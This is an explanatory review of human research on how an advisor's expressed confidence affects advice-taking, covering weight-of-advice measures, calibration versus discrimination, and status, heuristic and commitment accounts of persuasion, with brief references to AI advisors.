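# Advisor Confidence as a Cue in Advice-Taking: Human Evidence and Its Use for AI Advisors

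## How advice-taking experiments work and what they measure

Advice taking means revising a judgment or decision after hearing someone else's opinion. The person who receives the advice, such as a patient who asks a second doctor or a manager who calls a colleague before signing a contract, remains responsible for the decision. Advice usually comes with some sign of how confident the advisor is. A doctor may say "almost certainly", and an AI system may print a percentage next to its answer. The recipient can use that sign to decide how much weight to give the advice.

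Most evidence on how people use advice comes from the laboratory. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about 82% of which included laboratory experiments. In this field, the judge is the person who receives the advice and makes the final decision, and the advisor is the person or system that gives it. Expressed confidence is how much certainty the advisor conveys through words, numbers or manner.

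### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard design goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they saw a gap between two lines of work. Research on group decisions mostly treated members as equal partners, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither fits advice, where one person decides and the other only contributes.

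*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) describes a simple version of the experiment. Fifty people looked at six photographs of a glass filled with coins and estimated the number of coins in each. They then saw the photographs again, along with their first estimates and a number labelled only as advice from an adviser. The advice was always 20% above or below the true count. The participants then estimated again, and those whose estimates came within 10% of the true count could earn an extra notebook.

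The judge's first estimate gives experimenters a baseline for measuring how far the advice moved the judge. Making this estimate also changes behavior somewhat. Kämmer and colleagues report several studies in which people who had not formed their own estimate ended up closer to the advisor's. The reward gives judges a reason to report their best guess instead of a polite one, though the sums are small. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a typical experiment in which students received 12 shekels for dating 15 historical events, plus one shekel for each answer that was more accurate than average.

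Many experiments use no live advisor. The advice is either generated by a computer or taken from earlier participants' answers. This is artificial, but it lets the experimenter keep the advice constant and vary one thing about it. To study expressed confidence, an experimenter can show some judges only the number 180, others "180, and I am 60% sure this is close", and others the same sentence with 90%. If the experimenter assigns judges to versions at random, a reliable difference between the groups' final estimates must come from the confidence statement.

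Many experiments also ask judges how confident they are in their own estimates. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), for example, participants estimated air distances between European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each estimate. Judges who are more confident in their own answers tend to adjust them less in response to advice.

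Some experiments replace the numerical estimate with a choice. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, separates judgment tasks, such as estimating a product's sales value, from choice tasks, which are usually multiple-choice questions. The sequence stays the same: the judge picks an option, learns which one the advisor recommends, and picks again. Because a judge can't move partway from one option to another, researchers usually measure the share of final choices that match the advice. Treffenstädt points out that this measure is coarse unless the judge answers many questions. It also counts judges who agreed with the advisor from the start, so the informative cases are those in which the two began with different answers.

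Choice tasks have a clear advantage for studying confidence. An answer to a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong, so "90% sure" means a 90% chance that the answer is right. A numeric estimate is rarely exactly right, so a percentage attached to it means little until the advisor says how close counts as correct.

### Weight of advice

In numeric tasks the usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the judge's movement as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

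weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 160, receives the advice 180 and settles on 168. The judge has moved 8 of the 20 units toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.4. As Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) note in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, the formula treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, here 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 160 = 168. The weight would be 0 if the judge stayed at 160, 0.5 if the judge moved to the midpoint of 170, and 1 if the judge adopted 180.

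A few answers fall outside this scale. A judge who moves away from the advice to 155 scores −0.25, and one who overshoots it to 185 scores 1.25. Wang and Du found such values in 2.7% of the observations in their first study and, following common practice, reset them to the nearer of 0 or 1. After this change, a judge who moved away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignored it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

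The weight a judge gives to advice can understate its influence when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which judges gave little weight to both very distant and very near advice, but nearer advice raised their confidence in their final answers more. A judge who says 160, hears 161 and stays at 160 has a weight of zero, but may still have used the advice as reassurance. Experiments on expressed confidence can have the same problem. A very sure advisor could make a judge much surer of an estimate without changing it, and a researcher who recorded only the estimates would miss this effect.

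### Egocentric discounting and the case for averaging

Judges in the laboratory usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advisor's. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an early review that put the typical weight given to advice at 0.2 to 0.3 and a later meta-analysis that put it at 0.39. Researchers call this pattern egocentric discounting, meaning that people give advice less weight, relative to their own opinion, than its accuracy warrants.

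The usual benchmark for how much weight advice deserves on grounds of accuracy is the simple average of the judge's and advisor's estimates. Suppose again that the judge estimates 160 and the advisor 180. If the true value is 170, each is off by 10, and their average is exactly right. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this bracketing, since the two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If the true value is 190, the errors are 30 and 10, and the average is off by 20, the mean of the two errors. The average's error is therefore never larger than the mean of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth. So a judge who cannot tell which estimate is more accurate will usually do well to average them. Larrick and Soll suspected that many people wrongly believe that averaging two estimates yields only average accuracy.

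The benchmark assumes that judge and advisor are about equally accurate and that their errors are largely independent, since two people who both guess far too high gain little by pooling their guesses. When one is known to be more accurate, that person's estimate should get more weight, and how much more can be calculated with a Bayesian rule for combining opinions. If the advice is the average of four independent people's estimates, treating all five opinions equally gives the advice a weight of 0.8, so even a judge who moves halfway towards it is discounting it. A weight of 0.4 is therefore not proof of error by itself, and whether it counts as discounting depends on how good the advice is assumed to be.

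People do not always give advice a low weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik analyzed a Norwegian television game show in which 49 contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) by estimating such things as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestants could ask family, celebrities or the average viewer in their hometown for a second estimate, and they gave it a mean weight of 0.58. Compared with laboratory participants, they had more money at stake, had asked for the advice, faced harder questions and answered in public, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of these differences mattered. Kämmer and colleagues also found weaker evidence of discounting in choice tasks, and in one experiment on stock prices participants relied on advisors more than the advisors' records justified.

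Researchers have not settled why judges discount advice. Judges may do so because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advice, or because they think too highly of their own opinions. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment that narrows the possibilities slightly. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was the same in both cases. They apparently knew how to average, but something about one of the estimates being their own interfered.

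### What an average weight can conceal

A mean weight of 0.4 is often an average of very different responses rather than a sign that each person moved 40% of the way toward the advice. If people ignore the advice in 40 of 100 judgments, adopt it outright in 20 and go to the midpoint in 40, the mean weight is 0.4, although no single judgment has that weight. Real data often have similar peaks at or near 0, 0.5 and 1, and Himmelstein and Budescu stress that the cases at zero pull the mean down heavily. Much of what looks like mild underuse by everyone may therefore come from some people ignoring the advice completely.

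Some researchers model advice taking in two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied such a model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies and participants differed widely, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

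This matters when an experimenter varies the advisor's confidence. Suppose a more confident advisor raises the mean weight from 0.4 to 0.5. Every judge may have moved a little further toward the advice, or 10 of the 40 judges who refused the advice in the example may have adopted it outright while everyone else did as before. The mean is the same in both cases, so the experimenter needs the full distribution of weights to distinguish them.

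### Influence and credibility

Some experiments ask the judge to rate how knowledgeable, trustworthy or accurate the advisor seems, instead of measuring how far the judge moves toward the advice. These credibility ratings can differ from how much the advice influences the judge.

In Wang and Du's second study, some participants saw clear photographs of the coins and others saw blurred ones. The blur raised the mean weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.45, but rated trust in the advice barely differed, at 3.37 and 3.40 on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants who saw blurred photographs gave the advice more weight because they were less confident in their own estimates, not because they found the advice more credible. In the third study, both measures were higher for advice from a supposed expert, which received a weight of 0.51 and a trust rating of 3.88, than for advice from a novice, which received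 0.20 and 1.75.

People can also find advice more credible without giving it correspondingly more weight. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate, but according to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, the weight they gave a group's advice did not increase in proportion to its size. Conversely, experienced participants in one early experiment gave some weight even to novices' advice, perhaps because rejecting help outright feels rude. A finding that confident advisors seem more competent is therefore weak evidence that people give their advice more weight, and neither result shows that following the advice improves accuracy. The game-show contestants, for example, gave advice more weight than their own estimates, but their answers hardly improved.

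### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Whether a judge should follow a confident advisor depends on how well that advisor's confidence indicates accuracy. Three properties of that confidence matter, and people tend to conflate them when they call an advisor "well-judged" or "overconfident."

Two hypothetical advisors, Anna and Ben, each answer 200 multiple-choice questions and get 140 (70%) right. Anna says she is 90% sure every time. Ben says he is 90% sure on half the questions and 60% sure on the other half.

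| Advisor | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Ben | 90% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Ben | 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct. When Anna says she is 90% confident, she is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Ben's gap is 5 points at both of the confidence levels he states, so he is better calibrated.

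Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus mean accuracy. Anna's is 90 − 70 = 20 points. Ben's mean confidence is 75%, so he is overconfident by 5 points. An advisor can have no overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated. Someone who says 80% on questions where 60% of the answers are right, and 60% on an equal number where 80% are right, averages 70% in both confidence and accuracy, but their stated confidence is off by 20 points in each set.

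Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones; some papers call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity. Anna has none, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Ben's confidence averages about 78% on his right answers and 67.5% on his wrong ones.

Ben is more useful than Anna because of his discrimination. Suppose a judge working alone would get 65% of the questions right on each half of Ben's list. Always following Anna raises the judge's accuracy to 70%, and her statements give no indication of when to make an exception. With Ben, the judge can follow his advice when he says 90% and keep the first answer when he says 60%. The judge then gets 85% right on one half and 65% on the other, or 75% overall, even though Ben is no more accurate than Anna overall.

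If Anna corrected her overconfidence by saying 70% every time, she would be perfectly calibrated, but her statements would still not help the judge tell her good answers from her bad ones. The Brier score, a common measure for probability statements, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Anna scores 0.25. The correction would lower her score to 0.21, which is still worse than Ben's 0.19, even though Ben makes small calibration errors.

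Calibration still matters to a judge who takes confidence at face value. Suppose the judge is now right 80% of the time alone. Anna says she is 90% sure, so the judge always defers to her and ends up right only 70% of the time. With Ben, the judge follows the advice when he is 90% sure, ignores it when he is 60% sure, and ends up right 82.5% of the time. But a judge who has seen none of their earlier answers can't tell from a single "90% sure" whether it comes from Anna or Ben.

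## Theories of why expressed confidence persuades

People consistently prefer confident advice, as Woo (2025) notes in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*. There are four main explanations. The judge may treat confidence as evidence that the answer is right, apply a rule of thumb that confident people know more, defer to someone who seems to have high standing, or trust an advisor whose reputation will suffer if the advice is wrong. All four usually predict the same choice when the judge knows nothing else about the advisor, but their predictions differ once the judge learns more, such as how often the advisor's confident answers are right.

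### Confidence as evidence

Following confident advice makes sense if confidence tracks accuracy, and probability theory gives the exact weight it deserves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which were equally likely before anyone looked into it. The judge is 60% sure of A and the advisor is 80% sure of B. Both are well calibrated, and their errors are independent, meaning the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the advisor is wrong.

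Because the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the judge is right and the advisor wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The remaining 0.56 covers the cases in which they agree, which the judge can now rule out. The probability of B is therefore 0.32 ÷ (0.12 + 0.32), or about 73%. The judge should switch to B but be less sure of it than the advisor is, because the judge's own reasons for A are still evidence against B.

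The result changes if the advisor is overconfident:

| Share of the advisor's "80% sure" answers that are right | Judge right, advisor wrong | Advisor right, judge wrong | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 45% |

If the advisor's "80%" answers are right 65% of the time, the judge should still switch, though only just. If they are right 55% of the time, the judge should keep A. The break-even point is 60%, which is how often the judge is right. Once the judge knows how often the advisor's "80%" answers are right, the stated 80% should not affect the decision. An advisor who says "95%" deserves no more weight than one who says "80%" if both are right 65% of the time.

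The judge's own 60% also needs to be checked against how often the judge is right. If the judge's "60% sure" answers are right only half the time, the judge's opinion is no better than a coin toss, and the probability of B depends only on the advisor's record.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. If a well-calibrated advisor has seen all the judge's evidence and more, the advisor's 80% already accounts for the judge's reasons for A, and the judge should simply adopt it. When both favor A, the same arithmetic puts A at 86%, which is too high if they both read the same newspaper article.

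By this arithmetic, agreement from any advisor who does better than chance should make the judge more confident. Even an advisor who is right only 55% of the time should raise the judge's confidence from 60% to about 65%. But in Woo's experiments, participants often became less confident after an unsure advisor agreed with them, even though the evidence in front of them was clear. The drop was most consistent among people who had been much more confident than an advisor described as an expert. Woo concludes that people use an advisor's confidence partly to assess their own performance. That can be reasonable, because an expert's doubt suggests that the question is harder than it looked and that the judge's initial 60% may have been too high.

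On this account, an advisor needs only accuracy and the discrimination that Ben had and Anna lacked. The advisor's rank, manner and reputation matter only as clues to these. The account therefore predicts that if two advisors have the same hit rate at the confidence they express, they will have the same influence on a judge who knows those hit rates, however differently they talk.

### The confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration

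Judges seldom know how often an advisor has been right, so they need another way to evaluate the advice. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) proposed one in *The Confidence Heuristic*, a theoretical paper in game theory. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that, under this proposal, speakers show confidence in proportion to how certain their knowledge makes them, and listeners find a message persuasive in proportion to the confidence it conveys.

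Deferring to the more confident person can help two people make a better choice. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant. She has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better than the Italian one, and he knows nothing about either. She will probably state her preference more firmly. If he gives way because she sounds surer, they end up at the better restaurant, even if she never mentions her sister. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that this kind of exchange reliably leads to the best joint choice when the two people want the same outcome but have different information.

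Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge works only if the speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer who says a car will run for another five years may know far more about it than the customer, but the customer has good reason not to take the dealer's confidence at face value. The heuristic also requires most speakers to show about as much confidence as their knowledge supports, which even sincere speakers may fail to do. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) told half their participants that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test. Those participants became more confident in their own performance, even in private.

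Other researchers use the term "confidence heuristic" more loosely. Yates and colleagues (1996) discussed a similar idea in work on how people who rely on forecasts judge forecasters. According to Pulford and colleagues, Price and Stone later adopted the name without knowing of Thomas and McFadyen's paper. Price and Stone meant that people assume a more confident advisor knows more and picks the right answer more often. Studies of advice usually use the term in this looser sense.

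Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether confidence persuades, but Pulford and colleagues also tested whether knowledge produces that confidence. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture, like those police make from a witness's description, and couldn't see their partner's. On the key trials, one picture closely resembled the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners could talk before each made a choice, and their pay depended on both choices.

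In a pilot study, people worked alone. With a good picture, they chose the suspect 73% of the time and were about 71% confident when they did. With a poor one, they chose the suspect 7% of the time and were about 38% confident in the wrong faces they picked. When pairs conferred, the partner with the better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, the effects were similar whether partners met face to face or exchanged instant messages, which suggests that people convey much of their confidence through words. The partner with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, so speaking first may itself be persuasive.

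These experiments show that the heuristic can work, but not that people were using it. The better-informed partner was more likely to be right, so a listener who did the full probability calculation would also have deferred. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to break the link between confidence and accuracy and let the judge learn that confidence no longer predicts accuracy.

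In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people start with a "presumption of calibration", which means they assume an advisor's confidence is a valid sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on. In their view, once people learn how well the advisor's confidence has matched the facts, they use that instead.

The heuristic and the presumption predict the same behavior when a judge meets an unknown advisor. In the earlier example, the judge hears "80% sure of B" and switches from A. The predictions differ if the judge learns that the advisor's "80%" answers have been right only 55% of the time. A judge who relies on the heuristic alone still switches, because the advisor still sounds surer, while a judge who had presumed good calibration drops that presumption and keeps A.

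The heuristic and the presumption also make different predictions about cautious advisors. When two advisors have been wrong equally often, one after saying "certain" and the other only after saying "I'm not sure", the heuristic predicts that people will prefer whichever sounds more confident next time. The presumption predicts that they will prefer the second advisor, who has not been wrong when claiming to be certain. Experiments that reveal whether the advisor was right test these predictions.

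An advisor can persuade without being accurate under either rule. Under the heuristic, the advisor only has to sound sure. The presumption also requires that the advisor not be shown to be wrong, which is easy if the judge never learns the right answer.

### Confidence and social standing

Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, asked why people stay overconfident when it leads them into mistakes. They argued that overconfidence earns status, meaning the respect and influence that other group members grant someone. Overconfident people speak first, dominate the conversation, sound authoritative and show little deference. Others take these behaviors as signs of competence and treat the person accordingly.

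Part of the theory concerns the advisor's motives. The fifth original study found that people who wanted status more were also more overconfident. Mayiwar and colleagues repeated it in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026). The association was modest, with a standardized coefficient of 0.19 on the original measure of desire for status and 0.31 on an alternative one, according to the entry on *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* in FORRT's online atlas of replications. This correlation can help explain why some people act confident, but not why others follow them.

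The theory implies that confidence persuades the judge through the impression it gives of the advisor as a person, so the advisor needs standing more than a good answer. If so, an advisor could remain influential even after the judge learns that the confidence was unjustified. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested this in three studies published in 2013, which either measured overconfidence as it arose in groups or created it by varying people's tone of voice and posture. Group members gave more status to people who acted confident. Even after seeing objective results that showed the confidence had been excessive, they gave overconfident people no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

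That conflicted with experiments in which witnesses and job applicants lost credibility once their overconfidence was revealed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the witnesses and applicants had stated their confidence, while people in the status studies had mostly shown it through their manner. They ran a series of experiments to test whether this difference explained the conflict.

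In the first, 444 online participants were about to take a paid test of reading emotions from faces. Their score would be averaged with that of a partner, whom they chose from two men who had supposedly finished a practice round. Half the participants read a statement from each man. One said he had done excellently and better than the vast majority, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which the men talked about topics like where they came from and never mentioned the test. One man sprawled with his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again.

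Other versions of the experiment used an age-guessing test, women as the candidates, and students who either read the statements or met the candidates in person. For each version, the table gives the share of participants who chose the confident candidate before and after they learned the scores.

| Version | Participants | Confidence in words: before | After | Confidence in manner: before | After |
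|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, emotion test | 444 | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Men, age-guessing test | 201 | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Women, emotion test | 311 | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, laboratory | 256 | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

The poor score hurt the confident candidate too. In the first experiment, participants rated each candidate from 1 to 6 on how much they wanted to work with him and trusted him to do well. The rating for the man who sprawled fell from 4.12 to 2.82. He stayed ahead because the timid man's rating also fell, from 3.07 to 2.45.

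The ratings also show that the reversal in the written version was only partly a punishment for boasting. The confident man's rating fell from 4.39 to 2.80, not much further than that of the man who sprawled. Because the cautious man had predicted his own poor result, his rating stayed at 3.19, as the presumption of calibration would suggest. The penalty for boasting was clearer in the laboratory, where both candidates turned out to have average scores. The confident candidate's rating there fell by 0.89 points if he had boasted and by 0.41 if he had only acted confident.

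Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by plausible deniability. A claim such as "better than the vast majority" is easy to check against a score, but a candidate who only speaks loudly has made no specific claim and can later deny having made one. In another experiment, with 462 participants, both candidates responded to their poor scores by saying they had never been confident. Participants rated the confident candidate's believability at 3.63 out of 6 if he had only acted confident, and at 2.33 if he had put his confidence in writing.

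Perhaps people like a confident manner enough to forgive it when it proves unjustified. To test this, the researchers showed all participants the same silent videos, in which one man nodded as he tapped answers into a tablet and another shook his head and hesitated. They changed only what the behavior appeared to mean. Some participants believed the men were taking the emotion test, and others believed they were rating products online. Across the series, which ended with an experiment on advisors, a confident manner backfired only when it clearly referred to a claim that later proved false.

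The status account is therefore best supported for general confidence that isn't tied to a specific claim. An advisor with a commanding presence may keep an advantage after a bad result, while one who said "I'm 95% sure" about that result probably won't. However, most of these experiments asked people to choose a partner, and someone may want a confident teammate without giving that person's estimates more weight.

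Status also leaves open why listeners don't dismiss confident people as boasters. Chris Dawson and David de Meza offer an answer in *Psychological Review*, and the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* summarizes it. They compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail, which is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden of it. Overconfident people take bad risks, but able people make fewer and less damaging mistakes when they overrate themselves, so high self-belief remains a sign of ability even though everyone exaggerates. Listeners discount what they hear, so they underestimate anyone who doesn't exaggerate.

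This evolutionary argument applies to self-belief in general. It applies to a single piece of advice only if unjustified confidence harms a poor advisor more than a good one. An advisor who will never face the consequences of a recommendation can sound sure without risk.

### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that expressed confidence works like a pledge, persuading listeners because the advisor's reputation is at stake. They reason that people can lie or speak carelessly, so listeners need some reason to believe them. One such reason is that speakers will lose trust if their message proves unreliable. On this view, an advisor who says "I'm certain" stands to lose more trust if wrong than one who says "I think so, but check".

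The account predicts that confident messages will persuade more, which earlier research had already established. It also predicts that advisors who persuade people through confidence will lose trust if their advice turns out to be bad, and that they will lose more trust than advisors whom people followed for some other reason, who hadn't pledged anything.

Vullioud and colleagues tested the second prediction in three experiments. Participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved misguided, they came to trust the unconfident advisor more than the confident one. The third experiment and a fourth tested the remaining prediction. Some participants chose between advisors who differed in confidence, and others between advisors who differed in competence. After following the more confident or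 more competent advisor, they learned that the advice was wrong. Participants lost more trust in the confident advisor than in the competent one.

The reversal of trust fits the commitment account and the presumption of calibration equally well. Both advisors had given the same wrong answer, but the confident one was worse calibrated. A judge who cared only about future accuracy, and not about punishing anyone, would also switch to the advisor who had shown some doubt.

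The comparison with the competent advisor is more informative because the other accounts don't obviously predict its result. But a judge who cared only about accuracy could respond the same way. After one mistake, the competent advisor's abilities are still a reason for trust, whereas the confident advisor had offered only confidence, which the mistake discredited.

A cleaner test would hold accuracy fixed and vary what the advisor stands to lose. Suppose two advisors with identical known records both say they are "80% sure", and the judge knows that only one will be named if the advice fails. A judge who treats confidence purely as evidence should give them equal weight, while a judge who treats it as a pledge should give the named advisor more. If confidence works as a pledge, it should also carry little weight from an anonymous stranger whom the judge will never meet again, or from a machine,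 if a machine has nothing to lose.

The partner-choice experiments offer some indirect evidence about the commitment account. They support it on what happens after a mistake, since people who had stated their confidence explicitly lost their advantage, while people who had only shown it in their manner did not. But they count against it as a full explanation of why confidence persuades in the first place. On that account, a confident posture should have been less persuasive than a written boast at the start, because posture is deniable and so commits the speaker to less. Yet before anyone saw the scores in the first experiment, 69% of participants chose the man who sprawled and 68% chose the man who boasted.

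## Experiments in which the advisor's record is unknown

In many advice experiments, the judge never learns how often the advisor is right. Much of the evidence that people give more weight to advice from confident advisors comes from these experiments.

### Advisors who said how sure they really were

Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol published two well-known sets of these experiments, in 2001 and 2005. Both used quizzes on computer knowledge, according to *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017). The advisors were real people who gave their own answers and said how confident they were. In the 2001 experiments, judges were more likely to accept a recommendation when the advisor was more confident. Woo notes that the judges also assumed confident advisors had more general expertise.

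The first experiment in Van Swol and Sniezek's 2005 paper compared five factors that might lead a judge's final answer to match the advisor's: the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, the judge's trust in the advisor, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Only the advisor's confidence significantly predicted a match.

The other four predictors may still matter. Trust also correlated with matching, but it dropped out in a stepwise regression, which picks the strongest predictor first and adds others only if they explain something more. If judges trust confident advisors more, trust and confidence overlap and the regression may keep only one of them, so trust may be part of how confidence persuades. Judges didn't know which answers were right, so accuracy could influence them only through something they could observe, and the advisor's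 confidence was an obvious sign to use.

Sniezek and Buckley's earlier experiment better shows how strong the preference is and how much it depends on what the judge already knows. Wesson (2005), in *The Communication and Influence of Confidence and Uncertainty*, reports that judges followed the most confident advisor 63% of the time when they answered before hearing any advice, 71% when they heard the advice before answering, and 90% when they had only the advice to rely on. Agreement among advisors had an even stronger effect than confidence. Judges tended to adopt a shared answer even when the advisors were so unsure that they were probably guessing.

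### Why following natural confidence may be rational

In these experiments, confidence was often correlated with accuracy. Judges may therefore have been rational to treat confidence as a sign of expertise, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013). This could be true even in Van Swol and Sniezek's 2005 paper, where advisors were overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average. An overconfident advisor, like Ben in the earlier example, can still be surer of right answers than of wrong ones.

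The advisors' pay also made their confidence more believable. In the 2001 experiments, advisors earned a reward when the judges were right, and both sides knew it, so advisors had no reason to bluff and judges had no reason to suspect bluffing. The results may not apply to advisors who profit from a sale whether or not their advice is good, like the used-car dealer in the earlier example.

Differences in difficulty between questions can also make judges agree more often with confident advisors, even if the judges ignore the advice. On an easy question, the advisor will probably be sure, and the judge will probably reach the same answer alone.

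Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) came closer to separating confidence from accuracy. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, first alone and then in groups. According to Wesson, pairs chose the more confident member's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. In groups of five, the figures for the most confident member were 85% and 40%. The lower figures for wrong answers suggest that people also relied on something besides confidence, perhaps their own knowledge or the quality of the arguments. But confident members often prevailed when they were wrong, and Zarnoth and Sniezek concluded that confidence has an influence beyond that of accuracy.

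Even so, following a confident answer that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. Suppose two people disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the more confident person is right on 70 of them. The less confident person would get 70 right by always deferring, compared with 30 by never deferring. Always deferring means accepting the other person's 30 errors, but it is still the best policy if confidence is the only information available. To judge whether deferring is reasonable, a researcher has to know how well confidence predicts accuracy across all the questions.

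An experimenter can rule out these alternative explanations by assigning confidence independently of accuracy. When Sah and colleagues did this, confident advisors were more persuasive regardless of their accuracy, as long as judges got no feedback. Wesson also assigned confidence in nine experiments, using everyday expressions of certainty and doubt in speakers' written statements. More confident speakers generally had more influence, especially over people who were unsure of their own answers, whether that uncertainty came from the type of task, its difficulty or the timing of the advice.

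Experiments that assign the advisor's confidence show that confidence can change participants' choices, but they don't show that the participants are irrational. Participants don't know that the experimenter has removed the usual link between confidence and accuracy. If confident people are more often right in everyday life, participants may reasonably expect the same in the laboratory.

### Whether knowledge produces the confidence that persuades

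Pulford and colleagues controlled what each person knew in their experiments, giving strong evidence to only one partner in each pair. In the first experiment, both partners earned 40 pence if they both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they chose different faces, even if one was right. They learned their total earnings only at the end.

In the shape task of the second and third experiments, each partner decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. For one partner, the third shape was close in size to one of the two, which made the choice fairly easy. The other partner unknowingly saw a slightly different third shape, halfway in size between the two. In the table, the "target" is the answer that the strong evidence supported.

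| Experiment | Students | Task | Agreed on target | Agreed on another answer | Disagreed | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Nine faces | 60.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 82 | Two shapes | 85.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 78 | Two shapes | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

Pulford and colleagues counted agreement on the target as persuasion by the partner with strong evidence, and agreement on any other answer as persuasion by the partner with weak evidence. Partial η², an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, is here roughly the share of the variation in persuasion that the strength of the evidence explains, after setting aside stable differences between people. All three values are very large for a psychology experiment.

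The values for the shape tasks partly reflect how the researchers measured persuasion. In a pilot study for the second experiment, people working alone chose the target 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. If one person with strong evidence and one with weak evidence never spoke, both would choose the target about 48% of the time (0.905 × 0.53), and the researchers' measure would include this as persuasion. In the face task, the corresponding figure is about 5%. Conversation therefore seems to have raised agreement on the target from about 5% to 61% for faces, and from about 48% to 86% for shapes. The shape task left less room for improvement, but the results of the two experiments are closer than their effect sizes suggest.

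The face task also gives the clearest evidence that people changed their minds. People with weak evidence chose the target face 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% in the pilot. They occasionally swayed their partners too. People with strong evidence chose the target 66% of the time after talking, compared with 73% in the pilot.

Better evidence made people more confident, but by less than it should have. In the pilot for the shape task, people with weak evidence were right about half the time, yet they rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. People with strong evidence were right 90.5% of the time and rated theirs at about 86. Accuracy thus differed by more than 37 points, but confidence by only about 12. A partner who went by confidence alone could tell who knew more, but would greatly underestimate the difference.

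The experiments provide less direct evidence that this confidence persuaded people, because Pulford and colleagues varied the participants' evidence, not their confidence. Someone with a good composite picture could also give better reasons, such as that the ears matched. Participants rated their confidence only after talking, so winning an argument could have made them more confident. In the third experiment, the only predictor of confidence among people with strong evidence was how often they had persuaded their partners.

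The transcripts provide some evidence that confidence mattered. In one conversation, a student reported being 75% to 80% sure of a face, and the partner gave way because that was much higher than the partner's own figure. But suggesting an answer first may also have mattered. In the third experiment, the partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first 73% of the time. Students who did this more often also persuaded their partners more often, with correlations of 0.40 when they had strong evidence and 0.43 when they had weak evidence. Speaking first without suggesting an answer was not significantly related to persuasion.

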